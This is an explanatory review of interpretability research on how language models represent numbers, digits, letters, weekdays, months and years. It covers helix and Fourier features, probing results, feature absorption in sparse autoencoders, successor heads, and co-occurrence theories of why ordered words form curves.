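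A linear probe could read the right tens digit for every number from 0 to 99 even if the model stored no tens digit, only a smooth circle on which each number is 3.6 degrees beyond the one before. On that circle, the numbers from 30 to 39 run from 108 to 140.4 degrees, and the probe's target for a tens digit of 3 is 108. The probe can rotate the whole circle back by 16.2 degrees, half the width of that range. This puts 37 at 117 degrees, and the nearest of the ten targets is 108. After the rotation, 39 and 40 are each only 1.8 degrees from the midpoint between the targets for 3 and 4, so noise would cause mistakes where one decade meets the next.

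A probe for size would also partly succeed on this circle, as a probe for the day number does on the weekday circle. For numbers from 0 to 99, it would explain 61% of the variance.

The accounts differ on where numbers between the probe's targets should fall. If a model stores the tens digit itself, 30 and 39 should have the same position on its circle, with a jump to 40. Positions should instead advance steadily from one number to the next if the model stores a smooth wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a test of this kind on GPT-J by fitting a curve with a period of 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then checking where 3, 13, 23 and the rest fell. Each was roughly where it would be on a smooth curve. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

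### The helix and its patching test

Kantamneni and Tegmark combine the line and the waves in one formula. They model the activation for a number a as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{T},$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right],$$

where the matrix C gives each term a direction in the residual stream. With one period the shape is an ordinary helix, which rises along the linear term as it turns around the circle. With periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, four circles share one linear term. This makes nine functions, although the sine at period 2 is zero for every whole number.

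They chose 2, 5 and 10 because these periods stood out in a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations after its first layer. They chose 100 partly because they assumed that base 10 matters. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed the numbers from 0 to 359 but not when they included 360, so they treated the transform as preliminary. The list of periods may be incomplete. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained probes for every period up to 150 on sums in Llama 3.1 8B, and reliably recovered 20 and 50 as well as 2, 5, 10 and 100.

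A good fit does not show that the model uses the helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's value for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they patched in the real activation, the circles without the linear term, the leading PCA components, or a polynomial in *a*. The table gives the average rise at the best layer for three tasks.

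| What they inserted | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| Circles only | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 |
| PCA components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix reproduces 86% of the real activation's effect, while PCA with the same number of dimensions reproduces 74%, even though it can use any directions. The circles alone, without the linear term, reproduce 82%, so the linear term adds little for numbers below 100, where the circle with period 100 already indicates size.

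The helix is an incomplete description of how GPT-J stores numbers. PCA outperformed it on multiplication by 1.5, whole-number division by 5, and solving x − a = 0. These tasks presumably depend on something in the activation that the nine functions leave out.

Several controls support the result for addition. The helix still beat PCA when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect. Removing the helix's directions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

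Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results for the number in the prompt, with the helix and the circles doing better than the alternatives in most comparisons. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the additions, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. At the final token, where the answer forms, a helix for the sum fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two. The evidence that the models represent numbers with these shapes is therefore stronger than the evidence that all three add with the same method, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm.

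All of this concerns numbers below 100. In GPT-J, the first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

### Periodic structure without readable digits

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the Fourier transforms of number representations from every pretrained system they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 3, several non-transformer language models, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. They also found these peaks without a model, when they represented each number only by how often it occurs in a body of text. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, which is enough to make the counts repeat every ten.

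A peak does not guarantee that the last digit is readable. Fu and colleagues sort numbers into residue classes by their remainder on division by T, so for T = 10 the numbers in each class share a last digit. They prove that the total power at period T and its harmonics is proportional to the spread between the classes' average embeddings. If that power is zero, the averages coincide and a linear probe can do no better than guess. Even when the averages differ, embeddings within each class may vary so much that the classes overlap.

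Their proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor,$$

where ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of complete periods below n. The power at period T depends only on A, while B spreads out the members of each class.

With T = 10, A = 1 and B = 10, the formula gives e(n) = n, an ordinary number line. The numbers ending in 7 are scattered along it at 7, 17, 27 and so on. A linear classifier with ten classes can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so its accuracy on the numbers from 0 to 999 is at most 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. An evenly spaced number line has power at period 10 but no peak there, because its power changes smoothly from one period to the next. Other values of A and B can give a clear peak even when a linear classifier can't read the last digit. With A = 5, Fu and colleagues found the same peak at period 10 whether B was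 0.03 or 31, but a linear classifier was nearly perfect at B = 0.03 and barely better than guessing at B = 31.

They then trained models of around 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens of educational web text, using Llama 3's tokenizer and changing one thing at a time. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. Every setup in the table produced the Fourier peaks.

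| Training setup | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, original text | 85 |
| At most 8 number tokens visible to one another | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Only 1 number token visible at a time | 45 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 29 |
| Each number redrawn at random by frequency | about 0 |
| Gated DeltaNet, original text | 78 |
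| Mamba-2, original text | 77 |
| LSTM, original text | about 0 |

Randomly redrawing the numbers in the data preserves how often each one occurs but destroys its connection with the words and numbers around it. The peaks remain, but the digits are no longer readable. Swapping keeps realistic sequences of numbers but puts them in the wrong texts, and the digits are then only weakly readable. These results indicate that nearby words, other numbers and longer contexts all help make digits readable, and that none of them accounts for the full score alone.

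Architecture also matters. Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and the older LSTM are all recurrent networks, which read text in order and keep a running memory. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class spread was about a hundred times smaller. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference, but giving it a residual stream like a transformer's raised κ for the last digit to 39.

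The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, had a smaller effect. The scores above for the transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are for models trained with an optimizer called Muon. With the more common AdamW, the transformer's score fell to 72 and Gated DeltaNet's to 70, while Mamba-2's rose to 80.

For models trained only on addition, the tokenizer determined whether probes could recover a number's remainders. When a number spans several three-digit tokens, the last token of the answer is the sum of the inputs' last tokens modulo 1,000, so the model has to learn remainders. After training on such sums with up to nine digits, probes for remainders by 2, 5 and 10 were near-perfect with both optimizers. When every number and answer had its own token, the probes stayed near chance. On six-digit sums, changing only the tokenizer was enough to make the probes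 succeed or fail.

Which remainders were readable also depended on the number base. Training in base 15 made remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 readable. Training in base 16 produced no readable remainders, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the fact that 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of smaller numbers with no common factor.

Given these results, Fourier peaks alone don't show that a model has learned remainders. This weakens an inference in the 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *Convergent Evolution*. The 2024 filtering experiments are unaffected because they measured changes in the model's answers.

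In pretrained models the last digit is usually readable, even at the smallest size. A linear probe on GPT-2 small's embeddings, tested on numbers it had not seen, scored 99.9 for the last digit and 99.4 for odd versus even. The same kind of probe was at chance for remainders after division by 3 and 7, so the high scores are not just a result of having 768 dimensions to fit. The last digit was also readable in a middle layer of GPT-2 small for numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, but this is an easy test because the final token always contains the last digit. The remainder after division by 1,000 is a harder test, because the final token may hold fewer than three digits, and the score there was 98.

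Llama 3 8B also scored 99.8 for remainders after division by 3, a period with no special role in base 10. It remained at chance for division by 7. Fu and colleagues observe that such remainders become readable in larger or newer models, but their experiments don't identify what in the training causes this.

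## Letters and the alphabet

A model can learn alphabetical order only from how people use letters, for example in lists labelled (a), (b) and (c), because nothing about the letter Q indicates that it follows P. By contrast, the digits in "37" determine its place among the numbers.

A model may have information about which letter a token is, which letters a longer token contains, and where a letter stands in the alphabet. Researchers have studied some of these much more than others.

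| Information | Example | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of a single letter | "B" is not "D" | Follows from the tokenizer, which gives each letter its own embedding |
| Spelling of a longer token | " short" begins with S | Probes in GPT-2, GPT-J, Gemma 2 2B and several models with 7–8 billion parameters |
| Place in the alphabet | C comes after B | Mainly tests of the step to the next letter, with the most detail for Pythia-1.4B |

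The letter b can be four different tokens, "b", "B", " b" and " B". The whole alphabet can therefore take up 104 tokens, and the tokenizer doesn't connect the capitals with the small letters.

### Spelling in token embeddings

The tokenizer turns " short" into one token, so the model never receives its five letters, but the token's embedding can still encode them. Itzhak and Levy, in *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021), trained a small network to spell out a token letter by letter from its embedding alone.

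Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested for a simpler property, whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a nonlinear probe for each of the 26 letters, on sets in which half the tokens contained that letter. They kept related forms such as "stock" and "stocks" together in either the training or the test data, so a probe could not succeed by recognising another form of a word from its training data.

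The probes were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases detected) and is 100 for a perfect probe. Probes scored 93.7 on GPT-J's embeddings, 86.4 on those of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and 84.3 on GPT-2's. They scored 67.6 on GloVe and about 50 on random vectors.

If this knowledge came from alphabetical word lists, which group words by first letter, GPT-J's recall would presumably be much higher for the first letter of a token than for the second. It was 95.2 for the first and 94.5 for the second. Grammar accounts for only a small part of GPT-J's result. It gives some information about letters, since 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with about 12% of all words, but probes that received only a token's likely part of speech and name type scored at most 61.

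Kaushal and Mahowald also suggest that models learn spelling because tokenizers split the same word in different ways. GPT's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but otherwise splits it into "d" and "ictionary". They estimate that such a long word has more than 200 tokenizations in a large body of text, counting variants and misspellings. A model that knew the letters could connect these tokenizations. To test the idea, they trained simple word embeddings on text in which a random 5% of words were split unusually, and the spelling score rose from 63.2 to 66.0. With half the words split unusually, it fell to 62.3. The effect is small, and they did not test it in a transformer.

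An embedding may indicate which letters a token contains without giving their order. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained probes to predict the letter at each of the first five positions. The probes got the first letter right more than 80% of the time from the embeddings of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, but their accuracy fell with each later position. They were much less accurate for a fourth model, Amber 6.7B, even on the first letter.

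Llama 3 8B can nevertheless spell 94% of such tokens correctly when given a few examples. Hiraoka and Inui therefore argue that later layers recover the rest of the spelling. In Llama 3 8B, the probes' accuracy jumps about 45% of the way through the network. This evidence is weaker for the last few layers, because the probes there read the position where the model is about to write the next letter and may simply detect the coming answer.

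These probes were nonlinear because linear ones could not extract the letters from the embeddings. So in these models, a nonlinear probe can usually recover the first letter from the embedding, but the letter does not seem to have its own direction there.

### A first-letter feature with a gap

A linear probe can identify a word's first letter from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave the model prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, for the features whose encoder directions were closest to the probes. Most letters had one or two obvious matches, but none of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes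 did.

In one SAE for layer 3, the match for S is feature 6510, with an F1 of 0.81. It looks like a "starts with S" feature and is active on most words that begin with S. But it is inactive on " short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085 is active instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, so it looks like an ordinary token-level feature.

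Feature 1085 also supplies the information about the first letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But it activates about five times as strongly on " short" as feature 6510 does on its own words, so the two features add similar amounts of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by setting each active feature to zero in turn and measuring the logit of S relative to the average logit of the other letters. Setting feature 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect. After they took the S direction out of feature 1085, setting the feature to zero made little difference.

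They call this feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over the direction of a more general one, which is then inactive on inputs where it should be active. The cause is the SAE's preference for few active features. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. In a simplified model, the activation is s for any other S-word and s + w for " short". Consider two SAE features whose weights depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

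$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((s - \delta w)\cdot x\big), \qquad d_1 = s,$$

$$f_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x), \qquad d_2 = w + \delta s.$$

For another S-word, only the first feature is active, with strength 1, and the SAE rebuilds s exactly. For " short", the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the SAE again rebuilds the activation exactly:

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (w + \delta s) = s + w.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sum of the strengths on " short" is 2 − δ. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest at δ = 1, where the "starts with S" feature is completely inactive on this word. If the decoder directions must have length one, as in the SAE of Bricken and colleagues, the sum becomes

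$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which still falls, from 2 to 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues observed the same effect when they trained SAEs on artificial data. An SAE recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time instead of always, the general feature stayed active at about two-thirds of its strength. Absorption also appeared in a TopK SAE, which limits how many latents can be active at once, because absorbing one feature leaves room for another.

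The gap comes from how the SAE is trained, because a suitable feature could exist. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out when a single ReLU feature can separate a concept from everything else, which requires a flat boundary with the concept on one side. They stress that their conditions cover which features are possible, not which ones training will find. For " short", the linear probe already provides such a boundary, so the SAE could have learned it.

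Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. They also stopped counting at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that layer attention has already moved the first letter to the position of the answer, so removing features at the word itself has little effect. Other researchers have adopted the test, and *Tree SAE* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new type of SAE.

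Capital and small letters can also have separate features. In an SAE for layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with "l" and another for tokens that start with "L". They consider this feature splitting mostly harmless, because both features are easy to find and together cover the letter. Absorption is harder to notice, because someone who looked only at the words that most strongly activate feature 6510 would see words that start with S and have no reason to suspect an exception.

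The conditions for absorption also hold for ordered concepts. Every "Tuesday" is a weekday, just as every "short" starts with S, so a "Tuesday" feature could absorb a general weekday direction. If it did, finding a weekday feature inactive on "Tuesday" would be weak evidence about whether the model represents Tuesday as a weekday.

### Successor heads

Several language models have an attention head that turns a letter, number or calendar word into the next one. An attention step runs several heads in parallel. Each head selects earlier positions to read from and multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) searched for heads whose matrix maps "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "A" to "B".

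They used the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, ordinals, days, months, the abbreviations of days and months, and the letters from A to Z. To isolate a head, they took the embedding of an item t, passed it through the MLP of layer 0, applied the head's matrix, and converted the result directly into logits:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t).$$

W_E is the embedding table, W_OV is the head's matrix, and W_U is the matrix that produces the logits. The calculation leaves out the rest of the model, so the result shows what this head alone would do if it read only that item. The head passes the test on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Gould and colleagues call it a successor head if it passes on more than half of the items.

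Researchers found successor heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small, Pythia and Llama 2 models, but not in GPT-2 Large. In Pythia-1.4B, one head in layer 12 scored eight times as high as the next best. The head is necessary for predicting the next item in a sequence. When the researchers tried to read a prediction directly from layer 0's MLP output, the correct item was the top prediction less than 1% of the time, and the prediction for " Sunday" was " morning".

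Letters count for little in the definition of a successor head. If each item counts once, 200 of the 294 are numbers, so a head could qualify without handling any letters correctly. Better evidence for letters comes from Pythia-1.4B. Gould and colleagues collected 64 prompts from real text that continue a numbered or lettered list, such as one where B follows item (A). On all 64, the successor head contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

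The same head also helps to complete acronyms. For example, when it attends to "Defense", it can raise the score of "OSD", which ends in "D", the word's first letter. The head therefore appears to use both alphabetical order and spelling.

An attention head can turn A into B even if the model's representations of the letters have no ordered arrangement. If the letters' directions are linearly independent, the head's matrix, like a linear probe, can map them to any outputs. A head's success at naming the next letter is therefore no evidence that the letters lie on a line or curve.

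### Do letters share a code with numbers?

Gould and colleagues looked for such a shared structure in the head's input. They trained an SAE with 512 features on the output of layer 0's MLP in Pythia-1.4B, for numbers up to 500 and the items in the other lists. For each number, they identified the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared the same most important feature.

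This gave ten "mod-10 features", one for each last digit. They are related to the Fourier feature with period 10, since ten directions can be spaced around a circle. Gould and colleagues also found them without the SAE. A linear probe trained to read the last digit had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the corresponding features, and the most important MLP neurons were typically active at every tenth number.

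The same features partly describe other lists. The probe, trained only on numbers, gave the right position for 94 of 102 number words, ordinals, Roman numerals, months and days. The listed test words do not include the alphabet.

Vector arithmetic is a more direct test. If "fifth" contains the feature for 5, subtracting that feature and adding the one for 7 should make it behave like "seventh":

$$\mathrm{MLP}_0(\text{fifth}) - k f_5 + k f_7 \approx \mathrm{MLP}_0(\text{seventh}),$$

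where k sets how strongly the features are present. The head should then produce "eighth", and it does. The table compares the four kinds of list in Pythia-1.4B.

| Test | Numbers | Months | Days | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on numbers gives the right position | used for training | 10 of 12 | 4 of 7 | not reported |
| Arithmetic works when the new digit is higher | 89% (20 to 29) | 53% | fails | fails |

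The arithmetic works much worse in the other direction, even for numbers. Changing the last digit of 35 to 3 often produces an answer in the forties instead of the thirties. The head generally favours later items over earlier ones, but the mod-10 features do not, so they omit some of the information the head uses.

The failure for letters is not surprising, because a code based on last digits would group A, K and U (the 1st, 11th and 21st letters), which people have little reason to use in similar ways. The failure shows only that alphabetical order does not take this form at the head's input. The model may still represent the order in another form or elsewhere.

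Another experiment suggests that letters and numbers do have something in common. Gould and colleagues proposed that the representation of an item is a sum of two parts, one for its position i and one for its list s:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, i_s) \approx v_i + v_s.$$

The position part of "February" plus the list part of "A" should give "B". Two linear maps were fitted to extract the parts, and the combinations were correct for every held-out pair of items. They were also correct for most Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. The position parts of II, VIII and XII, combined with the list part of "A", gave B, H and L.

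The exceptions were I, V and X. Combined with the list of numbers, they gave 9, 22 and 24, their positions in the alphabet, so the position map had handled them as letters rather than Roman numerals.

This is weaker evidence of alphabetical order than it appears. The training data included the letters with their positions, and Gould and colleagues held out pairs of items instead of whole letters. The maps could therefore have memorised, for example, that I is the ninth letter. Only a test on held-out letters could rule out memorisation.

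The successor head also had trouble with the combined vectors. It output the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs, but for only 12.5% of the combinations with Roman numerals and none of those for letters. When the vector was supposed to represent D, for instance, the head output "Fifth", which matches the position of E but comes from the wrong list.

### The shape of the alphabet

None of these experiments shows whether the 26 letters lie on a line or a curve, whether capitals and small letters follow the same path, or whether A and Z are at opposite ends. Published measurements of this kind seem scarce, even though the method is simple. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) averages the activations for each value of an ordered property and runs PCA on the averages, but the properties it studies include bracket depth, indentation and position in a table.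 The paper warns that the averages can lie close to a line even when individual tokens do not. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives curves from word statistics and analyses months, years and US states in Gemma 2 2B.

A plot of the alphabet could provide much stronger evidence of order than the weekday circle, because 26 letters on a line have about 2 × 10²⁶ distinct orders, compared with 360 for seven weekdays on a circle. But alphabetical order might not appear in the first few components, because letters have many other uses. "A" and "I" are English words, "X" often stands for an unknown, and several letters are Roman numerals. These uses could separate the letters more than their places in the alphabet do.

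*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. In one of its tasks, a model counts forward from a letter, and the analysis averages the activations at the answer position for each correct letter. As with the weekday loop in Gemma 2 2B, these averages describe the letter the model is about to name rather than one it has just read. The task excludes counts that go past Z, so it treats the alphabet as a sequence with two ends by design.

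## Why ordered words form curves

People write "January" near "February" more often than near "August". In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues argue that patterns like this are enough to make a model represent the months as a circle and the years as a curve. Their proof covers word embeddings, a simpler kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from which words occur close together. They then look for the same shapes in language models.

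### From shared contexts to waves

Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more. The theory compares P_ij with its value if words were scattered at random:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

Two words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts score 0.67, and words that occur together as often as chance predicts score 0. In word embeddings, the dot product of two words' vectors is approximately their entry in the table M, so the shape of the vectors follows from M's eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns a value to each word, and multiplying it by M only scales those values by a common factor, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector corresponds to one component of the word vectors, and the words spread out further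 along components with larger eigenvalues.

The key assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them. March and May should score the same as October and December. A small example with the days of the week shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose each day has similarity 1 with itself, 0.6 with the days next to it, 0.3 with days two steps away and 0.1 with days three steps away. Monday's row of the table is then

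$$(1,\ 0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.6),$$

and every other day has the same row, shifted along. Now give each day j the value cos(ωj), a wave with k cycles per week, so that ω = 2πk/7. When the table multiplies this wave, the two days at distance d from day j, with similarity s_d, together contribute

$$s_d\big[\cos\omega(j+d) + \cos\omega(j-d)\big] = 2\,s_d\cos(\omega d)\,\cos(\omega j).$$

Every contribution contains the same factor cos(ωj), so the result is the original wave multiplied by

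$$\lambda_k = 1 + 2\,(0.6\cos\omega + 0.3\cos2\omega + 0.1\cos3\omega).$$

The same holds for the sine, so each k from 1 to 3 has two waves with equal eigenvalues.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Waves | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | constant | none, because PCA subtracts the mean |
| 1 | 1.43 | cosine and sine | 72% |
| 2 | 0.32 | cosine and sine | 16% |
| 3 | 0.25 | cosine and sine | 12% |

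The strongest pair after the constant places day j at

$$0.64\,\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\Big),$$

which is a circle in calendar order. The only inputs were that similarity falls with distance and that the week wraps around. The order is a consequence of those similarities too. If days two steps apart were the most similar (0.6, with 0.3 for neighbours), the wave with three cycles would win, and the circle would run Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday.

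The weaker waves explain why the circles are not flat. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted weekdays and months in Mistral 7B with a third component, and both loops bent out of the plane. Karkada and colleagues get a saddle shape for the months because the third component is a wave with two cycles per year.

### Sequences with two ends

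Years and letters don't wrap around, so their table of similarities has edges. Take the letters A to G, and suppose that similarity falls by 40% with every step, from 1 to 0.6, 0.36 and so on. After subtracting the mean, the two largest eigenvalues are 1.63 and 0.93, and the letters have these positions:

| Component | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.58 | −0.59 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
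| Second | −0.45 | −0.14 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.32 | −0.14 | −0.45 |

The letters form an arch whose ends curl in slightly, so the first component alone puts A and B in the wrong order. In this plot, A is also about as far from D (1.14) as from G (1.16), although A's similarity to D is 0.22 and its similarity to G is only 0.05.

Karkada and colleagues solve the general case for similarity that decays exponentially. The components are again sines and cosines, but the number of cycles is no longer whole. A wave of frequency k has the amplitude

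$$a = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2k^2}},$$

where σ measures how slowly similarity fades. Slow waves are therefore the largest. The first two components show a smooth arch, and the later ones add smaller and faster ripples.

Plotting one such wave against another gives a Lissajous curve, which has the form

$$(x, y) = \big(A\sin(at),\ B\sin(bt+\delta)\big).$$

The arch is the simplest example for an open sequence. The first and third components give a curve with two bends, like an S.

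A linear probe can still read the year from such a curve, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. In the theory, a probe that can use r components has a squared error roughly proportional to 1/r.

### How well the theory fits

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for the 25,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia. The similarity between two months depended mainly on the time between them, and the same was true of years. The embeddings of the months formed the predicted circle, and those of the years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted Lissajous curves. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

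The exceptions have plausible causes. "May" is out of place because it is also a verb, so it was left out when computing the months' components. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers them so heavily that those years are not interchangeable with others. The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute size.

In Gemma 2 2B, the activations for months and years had similar shapes. "May" was out of place in every layer when the prompt was that word alone, but when the prompt began "The month of the year is", it moved towards its place on the circle of months over the layers. A theory based on fixed word vectors can't explain this correction. The model also processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations, which the theory doesn't predict either.

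In the most informative test, Karkada and colleagues set the score for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as expected by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered table. The months, again without "May", still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between their embeddings also came close to the scores the researchers had deleted.

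The months keep their order because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". An embedding with one dimension per word could reproduce the deleted scores as zeros, but one with 1,000 dimensions has to keep the patterns that many words share. The time of year is such a pattern, and changing 144 entries out of 625 million hardly affects it. When the researchers used only the months and ten seasonal words, the order of the months returned, but it did not return with the number words "one" to "seventeen".

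A model could therefore learn the order of the months without seeing them listed. This may be less true for the days of the week, since few words are associated with Tuesday the way "skis" is associated with winter. The deletion test covered only months. The researchers altered the data only for word embeddings, so the evidence for Gemma 2 2B is just that the shapes match.

### Interference that helps

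A language model doesn't have to reproduce a table of word pairs, so the theory doesn't explain why the model would keep these shapes. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that the shapes save space. Interference between features that share dimensions is usually harmful, but Prieto and colleagues show that it can be useful when the features tend to occur together.

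Their setting, Bag-of-Words Superposition, uses text from Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Each example records which of these words appear somewhere in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, without order or counts. A network compresses this list of ones and zeros into m dimensions and tries to rebuild it. If w_i is the direction for word i and f_i is 1 when the word is present, the rebuilt value is

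$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big).$$

Interference is the sum of the other words' contributions to a word's rebuilt value. "December" has a direction similar to that of "Christmas", so its presence raises the rebuilt value for "Christmas", and this increase is usually correct. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network rebuilt it at about 0.2 instead of 1. The other words improved the result in 81% of the test examples that contained "Christmas". The negative constant b_i and the ReLU prevent most false alarms when "December" appears without "Christmas".

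With 1,000 dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle and placed "Christmas" and "summer" beside the months they occur with. PCA on the raw word lists gave the same circle, so the arrangement was already in the data. The days of the week also formed a circle when the researchers used general web text.

Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours this kind of sharing. To store each word separately and filter out the interference, the network needs directions with a length of about one, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words, here 10,000. If the network instead projects the data onto its m strongest components, the squared weights add up to only m. Without weight decay, clusters of related words became less distinct as the network grew from 200 to 800 dimensions, and adding weight decay made them distinct again. This evidence is about clusters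 such as sports and names, not the month circle.

The circle also depends on the network having few dimensions. In an artificial version with twelve "months", the network formed a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. In the networks trained on Wikipedia, the month circle also disappeared as the number of dimensions grew, but the first ten Roman numerals stayed in order.

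The two theories differ on whether adding dimensions removes the circle. An embedding trained to reproduce M keeps the circle however many dimensions it has, because the circle is in M, whereas a network trained to reproduce the words themselves should lose it once it has enough dimensions for separate directions. GPT-2 small has far too few dimensions to give every token its own perpendicular direction, but frequent words such as the months might still each get one. Comparing the same calendar words across models of different widths would show which theory describes language models better.

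### Distance along a curve

On the arch of letters, the straight-line distance from A to G was a poor guide to how far apart they are in the alphabet. Modell and colleagues prove that distance measured *along* a curve can be reliable even then. They assume that each value of a concept, such as a year, has its own direction u of length one, and that for nearby values cosine similarity depends only on their distance d:

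$$\cos(u, v) = g(d^2), \qquad g(0) = 1, \qquad g'(0) < 0.$$

For two vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so for small d

$$\lVert u - v\rVert^2 \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

Each short step along the curve is therefore a fixed multiple of the corresponding step in the concept. These steps add up, so the length of a whole path along the curve is the same multiple of the length of the corresponding path in the concept, however the curve bends.

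Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, using the layer 7 activations that Engels and colleagues had isolated with an SAE. To measure distance along the curve, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest routes through the links. The years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but they were not evenly spaced. A scale based on log(2019 − year) fitted much better than even spacing, with a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and measured distances. On this scale, the stretch from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. They chose 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, and tried the logarithm only after even spacing had failed, so the fit is close partly because they chose the scale to suit the data.

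Uneven spacing conflicts with translation symmetry, which implies that every decade should span the same length of the curve. GPT-2's training text may cover recent decades differently than Wikipedia does, or the SAE may have stretched the recent end of the curve. Nobody has yet compared the spacing in a model with the similarities in its own training text.

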